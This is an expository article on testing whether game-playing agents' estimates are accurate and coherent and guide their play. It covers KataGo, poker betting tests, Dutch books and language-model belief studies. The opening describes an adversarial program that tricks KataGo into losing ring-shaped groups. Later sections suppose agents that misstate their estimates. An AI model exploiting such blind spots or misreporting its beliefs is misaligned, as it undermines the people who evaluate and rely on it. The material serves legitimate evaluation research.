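An agent can also misjudge a position when it has all the relevant information. In Go, both players see the whole board, so missing information cannot explain a mistaken evaluation. KataGo plays Go better than any human but misjudges cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang and colleagues, describes an attacking program that exploits this error. It leads KataGo to form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo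 doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, but more searching did not reliably prevent the error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack could succeed even when KataGo used up to 10 million visits, or steps of search, per move. A Go expert on the research team learned to carry out the attack without computer help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

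Anyone could test for this error without an opponent by setting up a threatened ring on the board and having KataGo evaluate it, but they would have to know which positions to set up. KataGo's success in ordinary games gave little sign of the problem, and the researchers found it by training a program specifically to beat KataGo.

KataGo's developers have tried to fix the fault by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers trained against the updated versions. One won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. After the developers added more attack positions, another won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even with 65,536 visits per move. The original attack won more often against a KataGo without this training, so the added positions helped, but they had not fully fixed the fault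 as of 2024.

The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used a larger, more oblong ring than the original, but a human could still handle the positions easily. An agent retrained on the hands from a single-player test might similarly pass the test but make the same mistake with slightly different hands.

### Differences between the simple task and the full game

The main weakness of single-player tests is that an agent may evaluate its hand differently when there is no opponent. Ivanov and colleagues raise this objection to the card experiment. Participants who play against other people may think about those people's reasoning, beliefs and intentions, so they may use very different mental processes than when they play alone.

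Even without an opponent, people may respond differently to two descriptions of the same choice. They did when Charness and Levin rewrote the card bids as lotteries, which stated the consequences of each bid. Bidders in the card game had to work out those consequences themselves.

The showdown wager similarly isolates the judgment of hand strength, which a poker player normally makes while also considering the bet, the pot and the likely reply. An agent might refuse 3.5 to 1 on its Jack and still overrate the Jack when deciding whether to bet. The experimenter would then wrongly rule out an inflated estimate. A neural network has also never seen a hand without antes or betting, so its response to the wager might depend on how it handles unfamiliar inputs, not on the estimate that affects its bets in the full game.

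The experimenter can look for such differences by simplifying the game in stages, first replacing the opponent with the announced device, then removing folding, and finally offering the wager alone, while keeping the display and the order of events as similar as possible. Suppose an agent bets its Jack against the device at a calling rate of 0.70 but refuses the wager at 3.5 to 1. It may have overrated the Jack only while betting, or it may have known the Jack would lose but failed to register the announced rate. Offering the same wager mid-hand, just before the agent decides whether to bet, would help distinguish these explanations.

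## What do an agent's conditional bets reveal about its estimates?

A bet on the showdown measures only the agent's estimate of its chance of winning with its Jack. Whether a bluff is profitable also depends on how often the opponent calls and with which cards. An experimenter can offer bets on these too, then check whether the agent's prices are consistent with one another and with the facts.

### Prices as probabilities

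Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the opponent calls and nothing otherwise. If an agent puts the chance of a call at 0.6 and cares only about its average winnings, it gains by buying the ticket for less than 0.6 or selling it for more. Its estimate is the price at which it would either buy or sell. Philosophers call this price, as a fraction of the payout, a betting quotient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degrees of belief with their betting quotients.

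To find the price, the experimenter can ask the agent to name one, and the experimenter then draws a second price at random. The agent must trade at the random price, buying the ticket if that price is lower than the one it named and selling if it is higher. An agent that estimates 0.6 but names 0.7 risks paying 0.65 for a ticket it thinks is worth 0.6. Naming its true estimate is the only way to avoid every bad trade.

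### Conditional bets

A conditional bet can be won, lost or called off. It is called off if its condition fails, and the bettor gets the price back. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) shows from de Finetti's unpublished papers that he was using such bets by 1928. In his example, someone bets that if they throw a coin, it will show heads, and then doesn't throw it. They can't claim to have won, although in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

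De Finetti used conditional bets to derive the rule that the price of a bet on A given B must equal the price of a bet on "A and B" divided by the price of a bet on B. In Baratgin's reconstruction, de Finetti wrote down the gain in each possible outcome for a bettor with money on all three bets. If the prices break the rule, someone can choose the stakes so that one side gains in every outcome.

A construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the reason easier to see, because it builds the conditional bet from ordinary tickets. Let x be the price of A given B. Buy one ticket on "A and B", and x tickets on "not B". If B is false, these pay x, which is the refund. If B is true, they pay 1 when A is true and nothing when it is false. The result is the same as the conditional bet's in every case, so the tickets should also cost x together. If the price of "not B" is 1 minus the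 price of B, this gives

price(A and B) + x(1 − price(B)) = x,

which simplifies to de Finetti's rule.

### A Dutch book with a Jack in hand

In the three-card game, the experimenter can require the agent to bet when it holds the Jack, so that the opponent always has a bet to answer. The opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, which is to always call with the King and to call with the Queen one time in three. The table compares the true probabilities with the prices that two agents might quote before the opponent responds.

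| Bet | True probability | Incoherent agent | Coherent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent calls | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The opponent has the King and calls | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The opponent has the King, given a call | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The incoherent agent breaks the rule because 0.5 divided by 0.5 is 1, but its conditional price is 0.75. Its prices for the two plain tickets imply that every call comes from a King, while its conditional price implies that a quarter of calls come from a Queen.

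The experimenter can exploit this by selling the agent a ticket on "King and call" for 0.5 and 0.75 of a ticket on "no call" for 0.375, a total of 0.875. The experimenter then buys the equivalent conditional bet from the agent for 0.75. The agent loses 0.125 whatever happens, because any winnings from the tickets equal what it owes on the conditional bet.

| Outcome | Agent collects on its tickets | Agent pays on the conditional bet | Total, including the 0.125 |
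|---|---|---|---|
| The King calls | 1 | 1 | −0.125 |
| The Queen calls | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| No call | 0.75 | 0.75 (refund) | −0.125 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose it money whatever happens. The experimenter doesn't need to see the opponent's card after a fold, because none of the bets depends on it in that case.

The Dutch book shows that the three prices can't all come from one set of probabilities, but not which price is wrong. The agent could make its prices coherent by raising its price for a call to 2/3, lowering its price for "King and call" to 0.375, or raising its conditional price to 1, but only the first change would also make them accurate.

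The sure loss is also hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give the agent a sure gain. Here, the 0.125 measures how inconsistent the prices are, even if nobody collects it.

The example assumes that an agent pricing a call at 0.5 also prices "no call" at 0.5. The experimenter should check this by asking for both prices. An agent that priced each at 0.6 would pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets certain to return 1.

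### Coherent prices that are wrong

The coherent agent avoids this loss because its tickets on "King and call" and "no call" cost 0.375 each, or 0.75 together, the same as its conditional bet. More generally, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey the rules of probability. This is the converse Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Lehman and Kemeny.

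Yet this agent underestimates how often its opponent calls. It expects to lose 0.5 by betting its Jack and 1 by checking, so it bets every Jack, although at the true calling rate betting is no better than checking. If it always perceives three quarters of the true rate, it will keep betting until the opponent calls eight times in nine. Its bets on weak hands come from this error alone, since it knows that its Jack can't win a showdown and which cards the opponent calls with.

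An agent's conditional bets can be coherent even when its estimates are inaccurate, but the experimenter can check the probability of a call implied by those bets against the observed calling rate. After the agent has bet 32 times with a Jack, the difference between a calling rate of 0.5 and one of 2/3 is two standard errors.

An experimenter has to compare the agent's estimate with the calling rate in hands where the agent has the same information. When the agent holds a King, the opponent always folds a Jack and calls with a Queen one time in three, so the calling rate is 1/6. Across all the bets that an equilibrium player makes, the rate is about 29%. An experimenter who compared the agent's estimate of 0.5 when holding a Jack with this overall rate would conclude that the agent overestimates calls, when it actually underestimates them.

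The conditional price can also reveal an error when the plain prices for a call and a King are right. Suppose the agent holds the Queen, so only the King calls. An agent that overlooks this, like the bidders in Charness and Levin's card experiment, may correctly price a call and a King at 0.5 each but price a King given a call at 0.5 instead of 1. These prices are coherent if it prices "King and call" at 0.25. The agent expects to break even when called and to win 1 otherwise, so it values a bet at 0.5 and a check at 0, but betting actually loses 0.5 on average.

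A conditional ticket would also distinguish between two estimates that a plain showdown ticket can't tell apart. A player may give its Jack a 25% chance of winning whatever the opponent does, or a 25% chance after a check and none after a call. Only a player with the first estimate would pay anything for a ticket on winning that the experimenter refunds unless the opponent calls.

### Why a price may differ from an estimate

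All of this assumes that the agent prices tickets by their average payout, but it may have other reasons to buy them. If the opponent can see the side bets, the agent can use them to bluff. A player with a Jack knows that a ticket on winning the showdown is worthless, but buying one in public for 0.10 may make the Jack look strong. A bet with the Jack earns 1 − 3c when the calling rate is c, so the purchase pays for itself if it lowers the calling rate by more than 1/30. An experimenter who assumed that the ticket's price reflected the player's estimate would conclude that the player overrates its hand. The experimenter should keep the side bets secret from the opponent and settle them after the hand.

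A player can also use side bets to insure against losses in the main game. A player that bets its Jack loses 2 if the opponent calls and wins 1 if the opponent folds. If it also buys three tickets on a call at 0.70 each, it loses 1.10 in either case. A cautious player might prefer this to an uncertain result that averages −1, even if it correctly estimates the calling rate at 2/3. The 0.70 it pays per ticket would then include an insurance premium. Economists call this hedging, and Blanco and colleagues (2010) studied it in experiments that pay people both for their decisions and for their stated beliefs. The experimenter can remove the incentive to hedge by waiting until both the hand and the tickets are finished, then picking one at random to pay out. A program that maximises its average winnings has no reason to insure itself, so hedging is more of a concern with people and perhaps with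 language models that imitate them.

Money may also be worth more to the agent in some outcomes than in others, a problem known as state-dependent utility. Karni has written on it, as have Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose that the agent is in a tournament and a chip is worth twice as much to it after a call, because it is then close to elimination. Its estimates are those of the coherent agent, 0.5 for a call and 0.375 for "King and call". A ticket on a call pays in the more valuable chips, so the agent will pay up to

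(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3.

By the same calculation, the agent will pay 1/2 for "King and call", and its conditional price remains 3/4. These match the true probabilities, so the agent would seem accurate, and no Dutch book would reveal the error. To detect it, the experimenter would have to pay the agent in something whose value doesn't depend on the hand. With a trained program, the developer can check what the reward counts. A chip has the same value everywhere if the reward counts chips, but not if the reward depends on winning a tournament.

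The size of the bets matters too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but not both, so a bookmaker could not combine them into a Dutch book. Small stakes reduce this problem, but an agent may price trivial bets carelessly.

### Prices from language models

A language model can quote prices without a special betting action because it can read the terms in its prompt. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how coherent such prices are. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except none and all, which makes 14 questions. They did this for 100 stock-date pairs, asking each question in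 a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers.

They then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader who bought a third of a ticket on each separate range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did. No trading took place, and the models weren't told that anyone would bet against their probabilities.

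The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from an average of 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence isn't accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. They also caution that a model's answers may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

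Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. The way the experimenters asked the questions had a much larger effect. The guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when the model saw all 14 questions together, and rose when questions covered two stocks or two days jointly. "King and call" is also a joint event, so we might expect a model's prices in the card game to be less consistent than its prices for single events would suggest.

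An experimenter testing a poker-playing model should therefore ask for each price in a separate session, because a model that sees all the questions can make its answers add up without having used consistent estimates in play. Even in a separate session, offering a ticket at 0.70 might change the estimate that the offer is meant to measure, because it mentions a number. Irrelevant remarks also increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, in some cases tenfold. One remark was that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and another was that the user's gut feeling put the probability at about 70%.

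In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three language models predict whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three models also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds, starting with 1,000,000 units. Predictions with bets of at least 40,000 units were right 168 times out of 170, while those with bets of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time.

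The stakes show which predictions a model was more confident in, but they can't be converted into probabilities. At even odds, a model that maximised only its average balance would stake as much as possible on the predictions it was most confident in and the minimum on the rest. Placing wagers may also have changed the predictions. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds when the models placed wagers, compared with 2.9 points when they did not, although Todasco had only nine runs in each condition.

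### Offering bets to a network that can only play

A poker network trained only to bet or check has no output for buying a ticket. Its developers could freeze the network, leaving its play unchanged, and train a small additional output that reads its internal activity and accepts or refuses tickets. But if the new output were trained on the results of bets with a Jack, it would learn the true calling rate of 2/3, even if the network played as though the rate were 0.5. The ticket prices it accepted would reflect those results rather than the estimate behind the original bet.

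The developers could reduce this problem by training the new output on other tickets, such as bets on a random device whose probabilities appear in the input. The output could then learn how a ticket works without learning how often the opponent calls. But a network trained only on reward may not have formed an estimate of that frequency, so the output might have none to use when the developers offer it a ticket on a call.

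The alternative is to retrain the whole agent with tickets among its actions, but rewarding accurate prices may correct the mistake. To check for this, the developers can keep a copy of the original agent and compare how the two play their Jacks. If the retrained agent plays them differently, its prices are poor evidence about the original. Playing them the same way is reassuring but not conclusive, because an agent may not play according to the estimates it bets on.

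### Training a model against Dutch books

Experiments on language models show how much such training can change the quantities it is supposed to measure. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes penalising a model during training for the profit that a trader could guarantee from its probabilities. The trader may combine only a few related statements at a time, because checking a large set for complete coherence is computationally intractable in general. The paper has not been externally peer reviewed, and Dragonevskiy held the experiments' preregistrations privately instead of depositing them with a registry.

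Dragonevskiy first measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When all the questions had the same format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for dropping the project. A later analysis found larger profits when answers were compared across formats. For the smallest model, a trader could guarantee an average of 0.15 by comparing its answers to the same question in Russian yes-or-no form and in English true-or-false form.

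Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can produce such differences. If authors who write in one style tend to believe a claim and authors who write in another tend to deny it, a model that predicts text well might give the claim a probability of 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and gain 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. A poker-playing model might similarly price a call differently when the prompt reads like a strategy manual than when it reads like casual conversation.

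The first training experiment added the penalty to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was also learning to answer factual questions. On statements paired with their negations, the median guaranteed profit fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the questions alone. But in two of the four runs, the model became more coherent and less accurate, and its answers to questions requiring a chain of comparisons were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure, one in which the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5 and another in which it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

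The distorted price in the card game example was also 0.5. If a developer retrained a poker agent this way and it then priced a call at 0.5, the agent might have had that estimate all along, or the retraining might have produced it.

The next experiment also penalised the model for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without either penalty, and factual accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.8% against 83.2%. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. When Dragonevskiy kept the accuracy penalty but removed the trader, the profit on negations fell to 0.118, but the profit between question formats did not fall. Making a model give the same answer to different wordings therefore seems to require penalising the difference directly.

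With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same settings eliminated the measured profit on negations, but one run in four collapsed. Even before this training, the model gave nearly all its answers with almost complete confidence. A model that is certain about everything can easily be coherent, so a low guaranteed profit is weak evidence that its estimates are good.

If the developers applied the accuracy penalty to the opponent's calls, it would teach the agent to price a call at 2/3 regardless of its earlier estimate, which would defeat the purpose of the test. They could instead apply it to unrelated statements and hope that the agent learns to price consistently without learning about poker. There is some evidence that coherence carries over. In a replication on the model Phi-3.5, Dragonevskiy tested a way of phrasing negation that had not appeared in training, and the median profit was 0.005,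 compared with 0.126 for models trained without the penalties. But a new phrase for "not" is a much smaller change than going from factual statements to an opponent's calling rate.

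## Do agents play according to the estimates they state or bet on?

Even accurate and coherent prices explain an agent's play only if the agent plays according to them. Suppose a language model holding the Jack privately and correctly states that its card cannot win a showdown and that its opponent calls 80% of bets. The model then bets. By its own figures, this is a mistake, because at that calling rate a bet loses 1.4 on average and a check loses 1. An experimenter might still conclude that the model was bluffing, as the judge in Poker Arena does when a player shows that it knows its hand is weak.

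The model may have chosen its move using a lower calling rate than the one it stated, or it may have bet out of habit. It may also have estimated everything correctly but failed to turn its estimates into the right action. This differs from a fixed habit because the model may still respond to its estimates, but too weakly or only in some situations. It may also still have been bluffing, if it bet to make its opponent fold but misjudged whether the attempt was worth the risk. A sound estimate alongside a misleading action therefore doesn't prove that the model based a bluff on that estimate.

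People also depart from their own estimates. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) asked players of simple games how likely each of their opponent's moves was. Players often failed to choose the best response, the move that would earn the most on average if their stated probabilities were right. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that such studies usually assume that people prefer more money, and that asking people for their beliefs can change how they play afterwards. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid the second problem by asking for the estimate and the action in separate sessions.

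### Confident captures in Regent Chess

A stated estimate is easier to interpret when the agent has no reason to misstate it. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, collected such estimates in Regent Chess, a variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's one royal piece, the Regent. Each side's king starts as the Regent. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer that role to another of their pieces, and they can do so again 15 moves later. In its reply on every turn, the language model gave both its move and its probabilities for which opposing piece was the Regent. The software recorded every transfer, so Joshi could check these probabilities after the game.

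The opponent was a program that played a fixed strategy regardless of what the model believed, so the model could gain nothing by misleading it.

Joshi's main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability of at least 0.5 of being the Regent. Only one was the Regent (none of 22 in the first batch of games and one of 40 in the second). Over the captures that Joshi scored, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a guess that gave every opposing piece the same probability (lower is better). The confident captures accounted for about 99% of the difference.

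The model had no one to deceive with these estimates, so they were mistakes. But captures are an unusual sample, because a player can take only the pieces that the opponent has left exposed, and those are less likely to include the Regent. Joshi therefore also scored the probabilities from every turn after transfers became possible. They were still worse than the uniform guess in both batches, though by less. None of the other methods Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess either, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. The model's mistake was therefore to be confident about something that may have been impossible to work out.

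Only this model received the full set of measurements. A separate benchmark had ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models, so other models may do better. Among confident captures, GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The samples are too small to rank most of these models. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10 when Joshi allowed it a longer answer, so some of the differences may come from the settings.

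Joshi's evidence that the moves did not follow the stated probabilities is weaker. In an analysis of 91 captures, the main model had listed the captured piece among its candidates only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. But a capture can be a good move for other reasons, and a player should usually take an undefended queen even if it is certainly not the Regent. In one game, the model gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then captured the piece on the third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, and the model won.

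A better test of whether the probabilities guide the moves would be to offer the model two captures of equal value. If it takes the piece it rates less likely to be the Regent as often as the one it rates more likely, it is not using its stated estimate.

The study also gives a reason to measure estimates during full games. When Joshi showed the main model isolated positions, 89.3% of its replies contained a valid move and valid probabilities, but only 60.9% did in real games. For a second configuration, the share fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These figures don't measure how accurate the estimates were, but an agent that can give a usable estimate for one hand of poker may not be able to do so late in a long match.

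### Estimates decoded from inside the network

A model may have better information than it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested for this in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict a hidden fact from each model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They also asked the models about the same fact directly.

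One of Sobotka and colleagues' games was an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In this game, the probes predicted an opponent's card more accurately than the models' own answers did. The probes also did better in three of the four comparisons from other games. The exception was a word-guessing task for which the researchers had to use a cruder decoding method.

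A probe might compute the hidden fact itself instead of reading something the network had already computed. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the information in the prompt, using simple games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. This formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was. The probe on Llama's activity did clearly better, so the network had done some of the computation needed to identify the type, at least.

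Sobotka and colleagues then used the two-action games to measure what the models lost by not acting on this information. The prompt listed the payoffs, and the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability. For each game, the researchers calculated which action would earn more if the decoded estimate were correct. Always choosing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure includes tiny gains, such as those over a model that already picks the better action 99% of the time.

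Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play. Acting on its decoded estimates would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models would also have earned more by acting on the estimates they stated.

This could mean that the models had accurate estimates but failed to act on them, or that they acted on other, less accurate estimates and left the better information in the network unused. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to find the most accurate information available, whether or not the network acted on it, and they count both possibilities as a failure to turn beliefs into actions. But the difference matters to someone investigating a suspicious bet. If an agent's estimate is whatever it treats as true when it acts, then in the second case the agent's estimate is mistaken.

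Changing a decoded estimate can help show whether an agent acts on it. Sobotka and colleagues added a signal to the network's activity that pushed it towards a different estimate of the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices towards how they would have played against an opponent matching that estimate in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, pushing gpt-oss towards the estimate that its opponent had a higher card succeeded only about half the time. The decoded estimates therefore had some influence on the actions, but not much.

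The researchers also wrote the decoded estimates into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently increase their payoffs, in poker or in the other games. Evidently, a model can still choose badly with a useful estimate in its prompt. That failure is harder to explain by information being hidden in the network.

One cause was a preference for the label "A". When the better action was called "A", Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the better action was called "B", the probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers reversed the order of the actions. If a poker prompt called betting "A" and checking "B", a model with this preference would bet weak hands because of the label, regardless of its cards or its opponent. The experimenter can detect this by swapping the labels. Writing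 the model's estimate of the opponent into the prompt reduced the preference but did not remove it.

An agent can also play well without a good estimate. In one version of the two-action games, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, although the opponent's type was harder to decode than in easier versions of the task. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without identifying the type. An experimenter who saw only Llama's good choices would probably conclude that it had estimated the type, which it may not have done.

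### Two tests of a stated estimate

Sobotka and colleagues could calculate the best action because they knew the payoffs and assumed that the model wanted to maximise them. Yamin and colleagues developed two tests that require no assumption about what the agent wants. The experimenter collects many cases, asks the agent for a probability and an action in separate sessions, and later learns the truth of each case.

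If an agent plays according to the probability it states, its actions should carry no further information about the truth. One test checks whether they do. Suppose that in a longer card game, an agent holding a weak card always says there is a 50% chance that its opponent has the King, and the opponent does have it half the time. But the agent bets in 60% of hands when the opponent has a lower card and in only 20% when the opponent has the King. The opponent then has the King in 25% of the hands in which the agent bets and 67% of those in which it checks. The agent's bets therefore carry information about the opponent's card, perhaps learned from earlier betting, that its stated 50% leaves out.

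The other test is whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. A doctor who gives a higher probability of disease should be more likely to choose the actions that are most useful if the patient has the disease. The doctor doesn't have to switch at an exact threshold or always choose the best action, because Yamin and colleagues allow for agents that choose partly at random, as long as they are more likely to choose an option the better it is.

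An agent that states random probabilities and also acts at random passes the test for extra information, because its actions contain no information about the truth. It fails the other test because its choices do not respond to the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some approximately rational agent that sincerely holds the stated beliefs. The stated beliefs could therefore explain the agent's actions, but the agent could still be misreporting what it believes.

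For example, an agent might halve every estimate before stating it. Its actions would still shift consistently with its statements, and the statements would lose no information, because doubling them recovers the original estimates. To detect the halving, the experimenter needs to know the payoffs. A player that knows its Jack can't win and cares only about its average winnings should stop betting it when the calling rate passes 2/3. If the player stops at a stated rate of 1/3, it is not playing by the number it states.

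Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on medical diagnosis. GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout judged 200 cases from each of four datasets, and judged each case five times. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the action contained some information about the patient that the stated probability did not. Taking the action into account reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but it made no measurable difference for some combinations.

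The models did better on the other test, where their choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly violated the condition. In the other six, the evidence was compatible with a consistent shift but also with no shift at some probability levels. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what the models act on, especially for the strongest models.

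They also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another, as a Dutch book test does for bets. The models that did well on this check were not necessarily those whose decisions matched their probabilities, so an agent may make coherent bets and still not play according to them.

### Applying the tests to a game with an opponent

The medical tests assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and the hidden fact. Treating a sick patient has the same value whatever evidence led to the treatment. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on the player's own card, the size of the pot and how the opponent responds.

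If the experimenter ignores this, the test for extra information can give a false positive. Suppose an agent states a 50% chance of a call whenever it holds a Queen or a King, and correctly checks every Queen and bets every King. An equilibrium opponent would call a bet half the time when the agent has the Queen but only one time in six when it has the King. If the experimenter pools these hands, the agent's action helps to predict the opponent's reply even though the stated probability is always 50%, so the agent seems to know more than it says. But it may sincerely believe 50% in both cases and choose differently only because a King wins showdowns that a Queen loses.

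Pooling hands with different cards can also hide consistent shifts in betting, because opposite trends could cancel out. As a player's estimate of how often its opponent will call rises, it should bet its Jacks less readily but its Kings more readily, since a King wins more when called. The experimenter should therefore test one card at a time, with the same pot and the same earlier betting.

What else has to stay fixed depends on which hidden fact the agent estimates. If it estimates the opponent's card, the opponent must keep responding to bets the same way with each card, because those responses determine how much a bet earns against a Queen. If it estimates whether the opponent will call, the experimenter can vary the calling rate freely, because the payoffs of called and uncalled bets don't depend on how often each happens.

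The experimenter also needs to know how the opponent would have replied to a bet in hands where the agent checked. A scripted opponent can make this known by choosing its reply before the agent acts. The opponent should also forget each hand once it ends. Otherwise, an agent might bet a Jack at a loss to attract more calls when it later holds a King, and the bet would not reflect only the agent's estimate for the current hand.

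### Predicting decisions from one estimate

A single stated probability may be a noisy measure of what an agent believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore asked models 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision that depended on the same uncertain fact. They then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers.

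They call this number z. For decisions with two options, their model is

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants α and β describe how a particular question turns belief into action. If β is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as z passes a threshold. If β is close to zero, its decision hardly depends on its belief. A failure to turn estimates into actions would therefore appear as a small β, or as a threshold in the wrong place.

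To check that z is more than a convenient summary, Smolin and Wilder inferred it from the models' answers about probability and used it to predict their decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the answers. They used 500 cases from each of three areas, which were screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments and the game Werewolf. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of comparable pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For less capable models, the predictions were much less accurate. The models' stated probabilities were also relatively good measures of z, especially for the most capable models.

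Some questions presented the same choice in different terms. The model might be told to say yes if the probability was above one third, be told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or be offered a bet at odds of 2 to 1. All three should lead to the same decision. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two of these versions accurately predicted decisions in the third. Less capable models sometimes seemed to use the same belief in every version but apply different thresholds.

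The choice between betting and checking a Jack happens to have the same threshold. Compared with checking, a bet gains 2 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, so betting is better on average when the chance of a fold is above one third. An experimenter could present this choice to a model in four ways.

| Version | What the experimenter offers |
|---|---|
| The game itself | Bet the Jack or check it |
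| Threshold | Say yes if the chance of a fold is above 1/3 |
| Costs | Missing a fold costs twice as much as wrongly expecting one |
| Side bet | Win 2 if the opponent would fold, lose 1 if the opponent would call |

The model that stated an 80% calling rate should refuse in every version. If it bets the Jack but refuses in the other three versions, it can apply its estimate to the choice but does not during play. It may fail to connect the estimate with the game, or something about the game, such as a habit of betting, may affect its decision. If it also accepts the side bet, the problem extends beyond the game, and the 80% may not be the estimate it acts on.

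The Werewolf data are more relevant to bluffing. In this game, one or more players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and voting. Smolin and Wilder took transcripts of games between advanced language models, showed each tested model the information available to one player, and asked it questions such as whether it would vote to eliminate a particular suspect if this were the last round.

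That player was never a werewolf, so the models were deciding for someone with no such role to hide. They were also answering questions about a finished transcript, so their answers could not affect any game. The results show that a capable model can make decisions that fit its suspicions about others, but not whether a werewolf's private estimates would explain its votes. A werewolf knows it is guilty and may vote against someone it knows is innocent. Its vote would then differ from its estimate even if it were able to act on its estimates.

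### When to ask for the estimate

Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, had several copies continue from the same point, and compared the beliefs they expressed. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a probability that a model states immediately may differ from the one it would act on after reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed these changes in a setting with no opponent or hidden information. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid, fully visible at every step, to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. These are clear cases of a model making a bad move despite a correct statement, with no one to deceive, but the researchers picked them as illustrations and obtained the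 reports in separate queries.

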